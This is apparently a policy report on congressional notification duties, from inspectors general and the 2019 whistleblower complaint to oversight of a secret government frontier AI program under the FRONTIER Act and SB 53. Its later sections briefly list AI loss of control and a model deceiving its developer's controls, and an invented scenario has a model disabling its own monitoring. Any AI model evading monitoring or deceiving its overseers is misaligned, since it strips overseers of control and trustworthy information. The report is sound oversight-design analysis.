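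The documents contained much more than the earlier report. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) sets out their terms. After a two-year joint study, the parties could agree to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia to 5 percent, and a further study could lead to a limit of 20 percent. The special safeguards would apply only at sites involved in American cooperation. Legislators could see exactly what the U.S. government had conceded only after both governments had signed.

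Lee, Kim and Madhani (2026), in *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress*, initially reported that the entire agreement was classified, which would have been unusual. The main text was public by September 1, but two side letters sent to Congress remained classified. On September 16, eighteen senators, including two Republicans, asked the administration to release the letters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate Republicans, Democrats seek further information on Saudi nuclear deal*. They wrote to two officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had requested the 2019 audit as a senator.

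Trump also insisted that the agreement would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia established relations with Israel, a condition that does not appear in the agreement's text. He announced the condition on social media, and the rule requiring him to submit the agreement to Congress gave legislators no formal notice of it. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect in December 2026, although the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it harder to carry out.

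## Inspectors general and the 2019 whistleblower complaint

The auditors who reviewed the Saudi talks worked for Congress, and the agencies could decline to answer them. An inspector general works inside an agency and has a legal right to see its records, but does not run its programs. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general in many federal agencies and required them to report problems to both the agency head and Congress. Inspectors general usually have less to lose from reporting a failure than the managers responsible for it. In 2019, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies told Congress that the acting head of his agency was withholding a complaint about the president. His letters make it possible to trace which parts of the law helped him.

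### Three duties in one act

The 1978 act combines a standing duty, a scheduled report and an event-triggered notice. Under its current purpose clause, published on govinfo, the offices are a means of keeping agency heads and Congress "fully and currently informed about problems and deficiencies". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, the standing duty covers fraud and "other serious problems, abuses, and deficiencies", as well as progress in correcting them. The inspectors general's duty is narrower than that of the intelligence agencies, which covers all their activities. It does not cover a secret program that is working as its managers intended, unless the inspector general considers the program an abuse.

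The scheduled report summarizes six months of the office's work. The inspector general gives it to the agency head by April 30 and October 31, and the head has 30 days to send it to Congress. The head must make copies available to the public within another 60 days.

Section 5(d), as reproduced on the legal site OpenJurist, sets out the urgent notice. An inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the agency's programs must "report immediately" to the agency head. The head must pass the report to the appropriate committees within seven calendar days, so officials call the notice a seven-day letter. Under Directive 112, an agency head can delay the deadline by taking longer to decide whether a matter is important. Section 5(d) prevents this because the seven days run from the inspector general's report. The inspector general still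 has to judge whether a problem is "particularly serious".

Congress later added a trigger for obstruction. An inspector general who is denied information first reports the refusal to the agency head. If the information has not arrived 30 days later, the inspector general must notify the committees, according to amendment notes published by CustomsMobile. The inspector general does not have to judge whether the matter is significant, and anyone with the dated report can tell when the notice is due.

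### Why seven-day letters are rare

Inspectors general almost never send seven-day letters. Federal News Network, a news outlet for government employees, reports that GAO found that no inspector general sent one between 1990 and the middle of 1998, and only one sent any in the three years from fiscal 2008. The first finding probably comes from a GAO survey that 56 of the 57 inspectors general answered. Nobody appears to have published a government-wide count since.

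In August 2012 Representative Darrell Issa, chair of the House oversight committee, asked inspectors general whether they had sent any such letters since January 2009. He also asked about serious problems that had gone unreported. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General replied that it had not used the "specific mechanism" in section 5(d) during that period (DOT OIG 2012).

Issa thought inspectors general often kept the letter as a last resort, "to leverage agency leadership into taking action". An agency head who expects Congress to receive an embarrassing report within a week has a strong reason to fix the problem first. Threatening to send the letter may achieve more than sending it, but Issa complained that this left Congress entirely uninformed. If an agency quietly repairs a failure, legislators cannot judge whether the repair was adequate or ask whether other agencies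 have the same fault.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, because nobody counts the cases in which a threat was enough. The high threshold must also keep the number of letters down. Inspectors general can inform Congress through audits, briefings and testimony too, so one letter in three years doesn't mean that Congress heard about only one serious problem. Still, some legislators have worried that they were not hearing about some problems. Senators Grassley and Johnson reminded an inspector general that "serious or flagrant" waste, fraud and abuse had to reach Congress promptly, and pointed to the seven-day requirement.

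### The complaint about the call with Ukraine

A separate law governing the inspector general of the intelligence community, who works within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, imposes similar duties and sets out a procedure for employees who want to take a complaint to Congress. An employee may report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

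An urgent concern includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law that involves classified information and relates to the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee used the urgent concern procedure to complain about a July 25 phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complaint alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to help his 2020 reelection campaign, partly by investigating his rival Joe Biden.

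| Date in 2019 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | The employee submits the complaint | Urgent-concern procedure |
| August 26 | The inspector general finds it urgent and credible and sends it to the acting director | 14-day limit |
| September 2 | The acting director's time to forward it runs out | Seven-day limit |
| September 3 | The Justice Department concludes that he need not forward it | Definition of "urgent concern" |
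| September 9 | The inspector general tells the House committee's leaders that a complaint exists | No duty to write cited |
| September 17 | He reports an impasse with the acting director | Duty to report unresolved differences |
| September 26 | The House committee publishes a redacted version of the complaint | The president's decision to release it |

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019), Michael Atkinson, explained his finding in a letter to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. He argued that an official who asked a foreign government to interfere in an election would commit a serious abuse and might be exposed to pressure from foreign intelligence services. He connected this to Maguire's responsibilities by citing the intelligence agencies' work against election interference. Six days before the call, the Office of the Director of National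 Intelligence had created a post to lead that work.

The Justice Department disagreed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) held that the complaint concerned a diplomatic call, not an intelligence activity, and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community as Congress had defined it. The office wrote that an inspector general's job was "to watch the watchers", while the agencies were responsible for investigating foreign threats. It concluded that the complaint did not trigger the seven-day deadline, and the department sent the complaint to its Criminal Division instead.

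This is a stronger argument than most of the narrow readings that officials have used to avoid reporting. Congress wrote the procedure for wrongdoing within the intelligence agencies, and a general responsibility to counter election interference does not obviously make a president's phone call an intelligence activity. But the opinion established only that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. Atkinson pointed out that earlier directors had sent the committees even complaints that the inspector general did not consider urgent. Maguire replied at a hearing that those complaints had all concerned people in organizations under the director's authority (CNN, *Acting Intel Chief Testifies About Whistleblower Complaint*, 2019).

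The two sides also disagreed about who decides whether a complaint is urgent. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which represents inspectors general across the government, thought Congress had left that question to Atkinson. In a letter that October, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) answered that the statute let him determine only whether a complaint appeared credible, and that every official with a duty under the law had to check whether its words applied. On that view, whether Congress is notified still depends on lawyers for the employees' superiors, even though the trigger was meant to let employees get past those superiors.

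### What each letter relied on

In his letter of September 9, Atkinson told the House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, and its senior Republican, Devin Nunes, that he had received a complaint, found it urgent and credible, and sent it to Maguire. The letter cited only the urgent-concern procedure (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). That procedure required him to assess the complaint, send it to the director and keep the employee informed, but it did not require him to write to the committees if the director withheld it. His decision to write therefore seems to have been a matter of judgment.

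The letter did not describe the allegations, but it let the committee ask for a specific document. Schiff wrote to Maguire the next day. ODNI's general counsel replied on September 13 and defended the decision to withhold the complaint (ODNI, 2019).

In a letter on September 17, Atkinson relied on a different provision, which requires him to notify the intelligence committees immediately and send them a report if he cannot resolve differences with the director that affect his duties. He declared an impasse and explained that it was interfering with two of his responsibilities, one to the employee and the other his standing duty to keep the committees informed of "significant problems and deficiencies" in programs and activities under the director's authority (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). Schiff (2019) also treated this letter as a report that the law required.

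The standing duty would have been a weak basis for sending the complaint itself. Like the urgent-concern procedure, it covers only matters under the director's authority, and the Justice Department could have argued again that the president's call was not such a matter. Atkinson avoided that problem by applying the standing duty to Maguire's refusal to send it. He suggested that the refusal might reveal a gap in the law, and that the gap might be a significant problem the committees should hear about.

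The duty to report unresolved differences was more useful because Maguire could not avoid it by defining "intelligence activity" narrowly. The dispute over that definition triggered the duty. The provision is close to self-enforcing in this respect, because the more firmly an agency head insists that a matter is not reportable, the clearer the disagreement with the inspector general becomes. It still depends on an inspector general who is willing to report that disagreement.

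Neither letter gave Congress the complaint. Atkinson accepted that the Justice Department's opinion bound him, and he wrote that Maguire had not authorized him to reveal even the complaint's general subject. The Office of Legal Counsel later cited the duty to report differences as Atkinson's authority for notifying the committees. It said that Maguire had supported the notification, and that the resulting negotiations with Congress led directly to Trump's decision to release the complaint and the record of the call. The department had an interest in showing that the system worked, but its account confirms that its own reading of the law left this second route open. The committee released the redacted complaint 45 days after the employee had submitted it and, according to CNN's *Acting Spy Chief Joseph Maguire Testifies About Whistleblower Complaint* (2019), moments before Maguire testified.

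In remarks that the news site YubaNet reprinted, Schiff said that without Atkinson the committee "might have never known" of the complaint. This was probably an overstatement. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) reports from declassified records that the employee had spoken to the committee's Democratic staff before filing and did not tell Atkinson's investigators about this. Some of the staff therefore already had a tip, but Atkinson gave the committee official confirmation that a complaint existed, a finding that it appeared credible, and proof that the deadline had passed.

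### The limits of a fourteen-day review

ODNI's 2026 release, issued under Director Tulsi Gabbard, argues that Atkinson should not have found the complaint credible. He interviewed only four people, none of whom had heard the call, and did not request the White House's record of it. The release also accuses him of ignoring the employee's political bias.

Atkinson had disclosed several of these weaknesses to Maguire in August 2019. He wrote that the employee had not witnessed the call and that he had found some signs of arguable bias. He had not requested the record of the call because he expected long negotiations and the law gave him only two weeks. He had to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and he did not claim to have proved it. His critics are right that this is a low standard for an allegation against a president, but a higher one would have required a longer deadline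 and delayed notice to the committees.

Atkinson warned that under the Justice Department's reading, an employee who used the procedure in good faith might lose legal protection from reprisal if lawyers later decided that the complaint fell outside the definition. The department replied that other laws protected such disclosures. An employee deciding whether to come forward would still have to predict how government lawyers would read the definition, and perhaps rely on protections that nobody had tested in a case like this one.

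### Dismissals and a criminal referral

On April 3, 2020, Trump told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he was firing Atkinson, according to the Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment*. The law already required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump wrote only that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson. In 2022 Congress strengthened this event-triggered notice by requiring detailed, case-specific reasons.

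Trump did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice when he dismissed about seventeen inspectors general on January 24, 2025. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, held that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The fixed deadline made the breach easy to prove, but Congress still did not receive the notice in time to respond, and the agencies lost the officials who were supposed to keep Congress informed.

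Stronger job protection for inspectors general now looks harder to obtain. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The case did not concern inspectors general, whom presidents could already remove for any reason as long as they reported it. But the ruling probably leaves Congress little room to protect them with more than a notice requirement.

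Inspectors general do not always meet their own reporting duties either. Their Integrity Committee handles allegations against senior staff in their offices and must update Congress when an investigation lasts more than 150 days. GAO reviewed five investigations completed between October 2020 and March 2025. All five exceeded the limit, taking 427 to 1,246 days, and in some cases the committee did not send the required updates.

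The 2019 letters became a legal risk for Michael Atkinson seven years later. In April 2026 the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026) announced the publication of his closed testimony. ODNI's release that day accused him of ignoring the Justice Department and Maguire when he wrote to the House committee on September 9. The accusation is hard to reconcile with the department's 2019 statement that Maguire had supported notifying Congress, unless Maguire supported only the second letter.

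Two days later ODNI sent the Justice Department a criminal referral, a request for prosecutors to consider a case, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas report in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment* that the referral sought an investigation of both the complaint and how Atkinson's office had handled it. According to the referral's text, which Fox News reviewed, the possible crimes lay in the circumstances described in Atkinson's briefings to the House committee. In *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the referral of the employee an apparent act of retaliation.

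An inspector general in Atkinson's position today would have more reason to wait for an impasse and cite the duty to report it than to write early on his own judgment. In 2019, waiting would have delayed the committee's first official notice of the complaint by eight days. Congress could remove the dilemma by requiring an inspector general to notify the committees as soon as the director's seven days expire, whether or not the director's lawyers think the complaint qualifies.

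## A secret frontier AI program under each design

Congress already has a legal claim to information about any secret frontier AI program the government might run, under laws written for nuclear energy, intelligence and military operations. These laws differ so much that what legislators learned would depend largely on which agency ran the program.

### Three possible homes

Suppose a secret Office trains and uses a frontier model. The table shows the main duties that would apply in each of three places.

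| Home of the Office | Standing duty | Listed events and scheduled reports | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | All the energy secretary's activities | None in the same section | Committees with jurisdiction over the secretary's functions |
| Intelligence agency | All intelligence activities | Directive 112's criteria; new controlled access programs | Mainly the intelligence committees |
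| Defense Department, outside its intelligence agencies | Only the national security side of nuclear technology | Sensitive operations, cyber operations, special access programs | Armed Services and Appropriations committees |

The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, has the broadest duty. When Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Public Law 95-110* (1977) required the energy secretary to keep the responsible committees "fully and currently informed with respect to the activities of the Secretary". The duty has no significance test and no exception for sensitive sources and methods. It also isn't limited to nuclear matters, so it would cover a model trained at a laboratory for any purpose. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, has hardly changed since 1977.

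The same law lets committees that oversee nuclear energy use the staff and facilities of agencies that work on it, if the committees pay the costs and another committee in their chamber consents. A committee could arguably borrow a laboratory scientist to repeat one of the Office's tests. But the law requires informing only the committees with jurisdiction over the secretary's functions, and it doesn't name them. Officials may have read similar wording narrowly during the Saudi dispute. A program at a weapons laboratory might therefore report only to the Armed Services committees.

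An intelligence agency running the program would fall under section 502 and Directive 112. The statute covers activities carried out "for or on behalf of" an agency, so hiring a contractor would not end the duty to inform. But the statute does not define "intelligence activities", and lawyers could argue that training a general-purpose model is research until analysts start to use it. Some officials similarly defended their silence about the program Leon Panetta disclosed by saying it had never become operational. The argument would be weak for a large training run, because the duty includes significant anticipated activities and such a run is very expensive.

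Several items that ODNI asks agencies to report under Directive 112 fit an AI program well, including substantial changes in the capabilities or known vulnerabilities of intelligence systems and major changes to significant contracts. The agency still decides what is substantial. Since 2022, the U.S. Code has also limited how agencies establish controlled access programs, which only a short list of people may know about. An agency must notify Congress before setting one up, and the recipients include the Appropriations committees and the party leaders of both chambers.

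The Defense Department's standing duty would cover a model that helped design warheads, but probably not one that planned supply routes or chose targets for ordinary bombs. For those uses, Congress would depend on the 48-hour notices of sensitive operations and on the rules for special access programs, the Pentagon's most restricted projects. Section 119 of Title 10 requires a yearly report on these programs and bars the department from starting a new one until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The secretary may limit some details to the committees' chairs and senior minority members. The committees would learn that the Office existed, but they could wait a year between reports, which is a long time for a frontier model.

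The NSA belongs to the Defense Department but is also an intelligence agency, so section 502 applies to it. If the Office moved its model from the NSA to an ordinary military command, most of the standing duty would no longer apply, even if the model stayed the same.

### What recent and proposed laws would add

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has come through the annual defense authorization act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026 and finds that many aim to speed up the military's use of AI. ETO, a research group that tracks AI laws, counts 37 AI-related sections. The act also contained that year's authorization for the intelligence agencies.

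The provision most relevant to a secret frontier program creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that exist. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that these include systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The deputy secretary of defense must send the committee's findings to Congress's defense committees in a single policy report by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The whole section expires at the end of 2027, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, so it would not help Congress follow a program that began in 2028.

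The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a House bill on private developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and require their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. There are four kinds:

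- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or theft or alteration of them;
- loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage; and
- a model's use of deception against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

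Large developers would also send Commerce a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models.

Most of the bill's reporting duties would not apply to a secret federal program. The bill covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and does not mention federal agencies, so a court might well exclude them. A contractor would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the contractor's duty to report harm or deception could depend on whether government lawyers had approved the work.

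The summaries would also omit the program. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue over three years, and a government office is funded by a budget rather than sales. A contractor's summary would describe its own use of the model but probably not the government's use.

Congress would learn little even about private developers. From 2028 it would receive a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, excluding anything that could compromise national security. If the commerce secretary issued an emergency order restricting a model, a copy would be due to Congress within three days. It would go to the committees responsible for commerce and the judiciary, but not to the intelligence or defense committees.

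The bill's prospects are uncertain. One of its sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A duty to inform Congress about a government AI program would therefore be more likely to become law as part of a defense act, which Congress passes every year.

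### The White House's unpublished testing framework

In 2026 the White House developed a voluntary framework for testing companies' frontier models, under an executive order President Trump signed earlier that year. The framework shows how the executive branch shares information about frontier AI when no duty clearly requires it to, though it is not a secret program to build AI.

Officials announced on August 3 that they had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release. Its benchmarks and the thresholds that decide which models it covers are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI,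 Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The public record of what officials told Congress is thin. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" two days after the announcement. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described a letter from two Democratic senators asking how far the industry had influenced the framework. The letter does not rule out a private briefing to a committee. But senators rarely ask in writing for facts they already have, so these two probably lacked the information and knew less about the industry's influence than the three companies did.

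A coalition of outside groups from the left and right also called for publication, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government gave it 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The first page revealed little beyond the names of two White House technology officials. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

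No standing duty clearly covers the framework. Within the White House, the science office released the redacted records and the Office of the National Cyber Director sent the later refusal. The nuclear duty, however, falls on the energy secretary, and section 502 on agencies involved in intelligence activities. Rules for examining companies' products are not obviously an intelligence activity, even if they use classified benchmarks. If the NSA or a national laboratory ran some of the tests, it would have to report that part to the committees that oversee it. Congress had a similar problem in 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission had the duty to report but diplomats held the secret of the wartime agreements with Britain.

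An event-triggered notice would have suited the framework well. Congress could have required the White House to send the finished document to named committees within a week after August 1, a trigger date nobody could dispute. Each 30-day preview also begins on a definite date, when a company gives the government access. The company would have its own record of that date, so an investigator could check whether officials had reported it.

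Test results are less useful to Congress if the testers depend on officials whose policy the results might call into question. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI center were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence. Informal reporting also tends to leave fewer documents, which makes it harder for a committee to find out later who knew about a test result.

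### Why AI programs are harder to write triggers for

In other fields, the triggers that worked best were observable events that happened at a definite time, such as the president signing a finding or soldiers landing in a country. A model's abilities usually improve over months, through better training and better tools, and any single day may not stand out. To require notice when the Office's model becomes dangerous, a drafter has to pick a test and a score. If the threshold is 80 percent, a model that scores 79 requires no notice, although it may be nearly as capable as one that scores 81.

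A test can also stop being informative soon after a legislature adopts it. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 a model scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the news site QbitAI. If Congress had adopted a rule in the summer of 2025 requiring notice once a model scored 50 percent, the trigger would have worked once and then revealed nothing about further progress, because a test cannot distinguish a model that has nearly solved it from a much better one. Congress may not update a trigger that quickly. It has rewritten its 1974 rule on "timely" notice of covert action twice, and the law still sets no limit on how many days notice can be delayed.

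The FRONTIER Act would partly address outdated tests by making someone responsible for replacing them, which a score written into a statute cannot do. The largest private developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who could lose their licenses if new technology made their methods obsolete. A verifier would also have seven days to report after deciding that a model's new capabilities had invalidated an earlier finding.

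A third difficulty is that the people who build a model usually test it as well. They decide when to test, how long the model may work on a problem and which tools it may use, all of which affect the score. Managers who wanted to stay below a threshold could run a weak test without lying, or postpone the test. The rules on military cyber operations have a similar weakness, because the 48-hour notice depends partly on the military's own estimate of an operation's impact. An AI trigger may depend entirely on the developer's own estimate.

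Spending can help Congress detect the training of a frontier model, but it is less help in detecting new uses of one. Training is a costly action of the kind Lupia and McCubbins describe, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, so the Office would have trouble hiding a new training run from the Appropriations committees. Once the model exists, however, giving it a new task costs almost nothing. An Office that had used it to translate foreign documents could start using it to search Americans' tax records the next day, without a new contract or a request for money.

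### California's mix of notices and summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and combines event-triggered notices with regular reports. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act copies much of this design but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

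The incident notice works for events such as a theft of model weights. The summary is due even if nothing has happened, so it can reveal a slow rise in capability that never triggers a notice. If a developer's summaries describe a model as no help to a hacker in March, some help in June and a great deal of help in September, a reader can see the trend.

California's SB 53 counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could copy a model without causing such harm and the developer would not have to report it under that item. The FRONTIER Act removed this condition. It also requires a developer to get Commerce's agreement before sending its summaries less often, whereas SB 53 lets the developer propose another reasonable schedule in writing.

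Under both laws, the developer writes the summary and the legislature is the last to hear. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly report that anonymizes and aggregates information about incidents. A legislator who reads that there were four incidents may be unable to tell whether one was the theft of a whole model. Anonymizing would make little sense for a single government program, because everyone cleared to read the report would know which developer it described. A law for such a program would have to require reports of the individual incidents to go to a committee that could keep them secret.

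If passed, the FRONTIER Act would probably stop California from enforcing its own reporting rules, because it bars states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area. State attorneys general could still ask to receive the federal reports. Neither measure helps much with the government's own work, since California's SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

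### The case for regular evidence

Published proposals about informing legislatures mostly deal with private models, but some of their ideas apply even more strongly to the government's own models. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and send Congress annual updates. Daniel Ho of Stanford argues that the government needs reports of harmful events as well as testing before release, so that it can "learn about the technology as it evolves" (Biometric Update). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

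There is a strong case for applying these ideas together to a secret program. A schedule would require the Office to send test results to its committee on fixed dates, so its managers could not stay silent by arguing that nothing significant had happened. The committee would receive scores, methods and failed attempts, not just an official's assurance that the model was safe, and could compare each report with the last. Notices would cover incidents that could not wait for the next report. An outside verifier with clearance would send its findings to the committee and the Office at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to do with Commerce and the developer. The bill would also require a verifier to describe any limits on its access, so the committee would learn what the Office had refused to show.

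The private market offers some protection that a secret program lacks, which also strengthens the case. Customers and independent researchers can test a commercial model and find faults that its developer missed or did not disclose. Only the Office's staff and users could test the Office's model, and they could not publish what they found.

One objection is that detailed test results are dangerous to share. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of power station would be valuable to a thief, and a list of the model's failures would help an enemy defeat it. This is a good reason to restrict such reports to a few members and cleared staff, but not to withhold them entirely, since the intelligence committees already receive comparably sensitive secrets.

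Timing is a more serious problem for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. With annual updates, one report could have listed the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier as about 5 percent, and the next could have come out shortly before models nearly solved it. Reports every three months would fit the technology better, though they would take more of a small staff's time. If the Energy Department housed the Office, it would have a further conflict of interest because it would be testing its own model.

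### Ten invented events

To compare the two designs, suppose that one law gives the Office a standing duty like section 502's. Another requires notice within 72 hours of five listed events:

- a model reaches a set score on a listed test;
- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights or copies them;
- operators lose control of a model;
- a foreign government receives access to a model; or
- a model contributes to a death or serious injury.

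The table runs ten invented events through both laws. The last column contains guesses about how officials would behave, based on the earlier cases.

| Invented event | Event list | Standing duty |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the set score on a test of hacking skill | Notice due | Officials would probably report it, perhaps after a second test |
| Over eight months it improves on six tests but reaches no set score | Nothing due | Covered, but someone has to notice the trend and think it matters |
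| A technician copies the weights to an unapproved computer | Notice due | Officials would probably report it, perhaps late or vaguely |
| The model disables its own monitoring for an afternoon | Notice due if this counts as loss of control | Covered, but managers may call it a software fault |
| Lawyers decide that an old statute lets the model read stored private messages | Nothing due | Covered, but officials may call the opinion routine |
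| The Office lends the model to a tax agency to screen Americans' records | Nothing due | Covered, but officials may call it a small extension of existing work |
| Managers cancel a test of whether the model can help make biological weapons | Nothing due | Covered, but few managers would volunteer it |
| A contractor takes over training in its own data center | Nothing due | Covered, because the work is still for the Office |
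| An allied intelligence service starts using the model | Notice due | Officials would probably report it if the ally agreed |
| The model misidentifies a building, and soldiers kill a civilian there | Notice due | Officials would probably report the death, perhaps without the model's part in it |

The standing duty covers all ten events and the list covers five. The list covers half because of the events chosen for the example, and a different set could change that share. Officials might not report everything the standing duty covers, because it leaves them room to keep quiet about nearly all of the events.

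The cancelled test is the most troublesome, because it can prevent another notice. If the Office never runs the test, the model never reaches the score that triggers a notice, and the committee can't safely infer from silence that nothing happened. Congress could fix this by requiring the Office to run listed tests every three months and to report any it had missed. A missed deadline would then trigger a notice even if managers preferred not to know the test's result.

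If the weights are stored on a contractor's computers, lawyers may say that a theft there did not involve the Office. A drafter could avoid this by covering every copy of the model, whoever holds it. Under the Energy Department's duty, which refers to "the activities of the Secretary", officials might also claim that the training had become the contractor's activity, even though the department was paying for it. Section 502 is clearer because it refers to work done on an agency's behalf.

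Directive 112's 30-day notice of significant legal interpretations is already a precedent for reporting the legal opinion. A list for the Office could improve on it by requiring notice of every written opinion on what the AI model may do with Americans' data, significant or not. The list could also require notice whenever a new agency receives access, which would include the tax agency. No one would have to judge importance to apply either trigger, and both events leave a document.

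With these additions, the list would cover nine of the ten events, and a quarterly report of all test scores would cover the slow rise. This success is a little misleading, because anybody can write triggers for events already in a table. The drafters of the War Powers Resolution had no such table for cyber operations. A fair test would use events that the list's authors had not thought of, which nobody can supply in advance.

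### The arithmetic of lists and open duties

One way to compare the designs is by the share of important events that officials report under each. With a list of events that require notice, that share is *f* × *L*, where *f* is the share of important events that the list covers and *L* is the share of listed events that officials actually report. Under a standing duty alone, the share is *S*.

Suppose there are 20 important events and the notice law lists half of them. Suppose also that officials report 90 percent of listed events under that law and 40 percent of all events under a standing duty. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Congress would hear of 20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 events under the notice law alone and 20 × 0.4 = 8 under the standing duty alone. If both laws apply, Congress would hear of 9 listed events and 4 of the 10 unlisted ones, or 13 in total.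 This assumes that officials who ignore an explicit deadline will not report the same event under the vaguer duty.

Adding a list may make officials less willing to report anything else, as critics of the intelligence agencies' criteria feared. If reporting of unlisted events falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, the two laws together catch 9 + 1 = 10 events. The table also shows the results if the list goes out of date and covers only 30 percent of important events.

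| Illustrative case, 20 events | List alone | Standing duty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| List covers 50%; officials still report 40% of unlisted events | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| List covers 50%; reporting of unlisted events falls to 10% | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| List covers 30%; officials still report 40% of unlisted events | 5.4 | 8 | 11 |
| List covers 30%; reporting of unlisted events falls to 10% | 5.4 | 8 | 6.8 |

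A list alone beats a standing duty alone when *f* exceeds *S*/*L*, which with these figures is 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent. A list that covers half of the important events is only slightly above that threshold, so a few outdated tests could reverse the result. The comparison is just as sensitive to officials' honesty. If they reported half of all events under the standing duty instead of 40 percent, the list would need to cover more than about 56 percent of important events to do better.

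In the last row, adding a list to a standing duty leaves Congress worse informed than the standing duty alone. Let *U* be the share of unlisted events that officials still report once the list exists. Under both laws together, Congress learns of *f* × *L* + (1 − *f*) × *U* of all events, which exceeds *S* when *f* is greater than (*S* − *U*)/(*L* − *U*). With *U* at 10 percent, this threshold is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. A list would do harm only if it became quite outdated and officials treated it as the limit of their duty. The evidence that officials treat lists this way is fairly weak, but AI could make a list outdated within a year or two.

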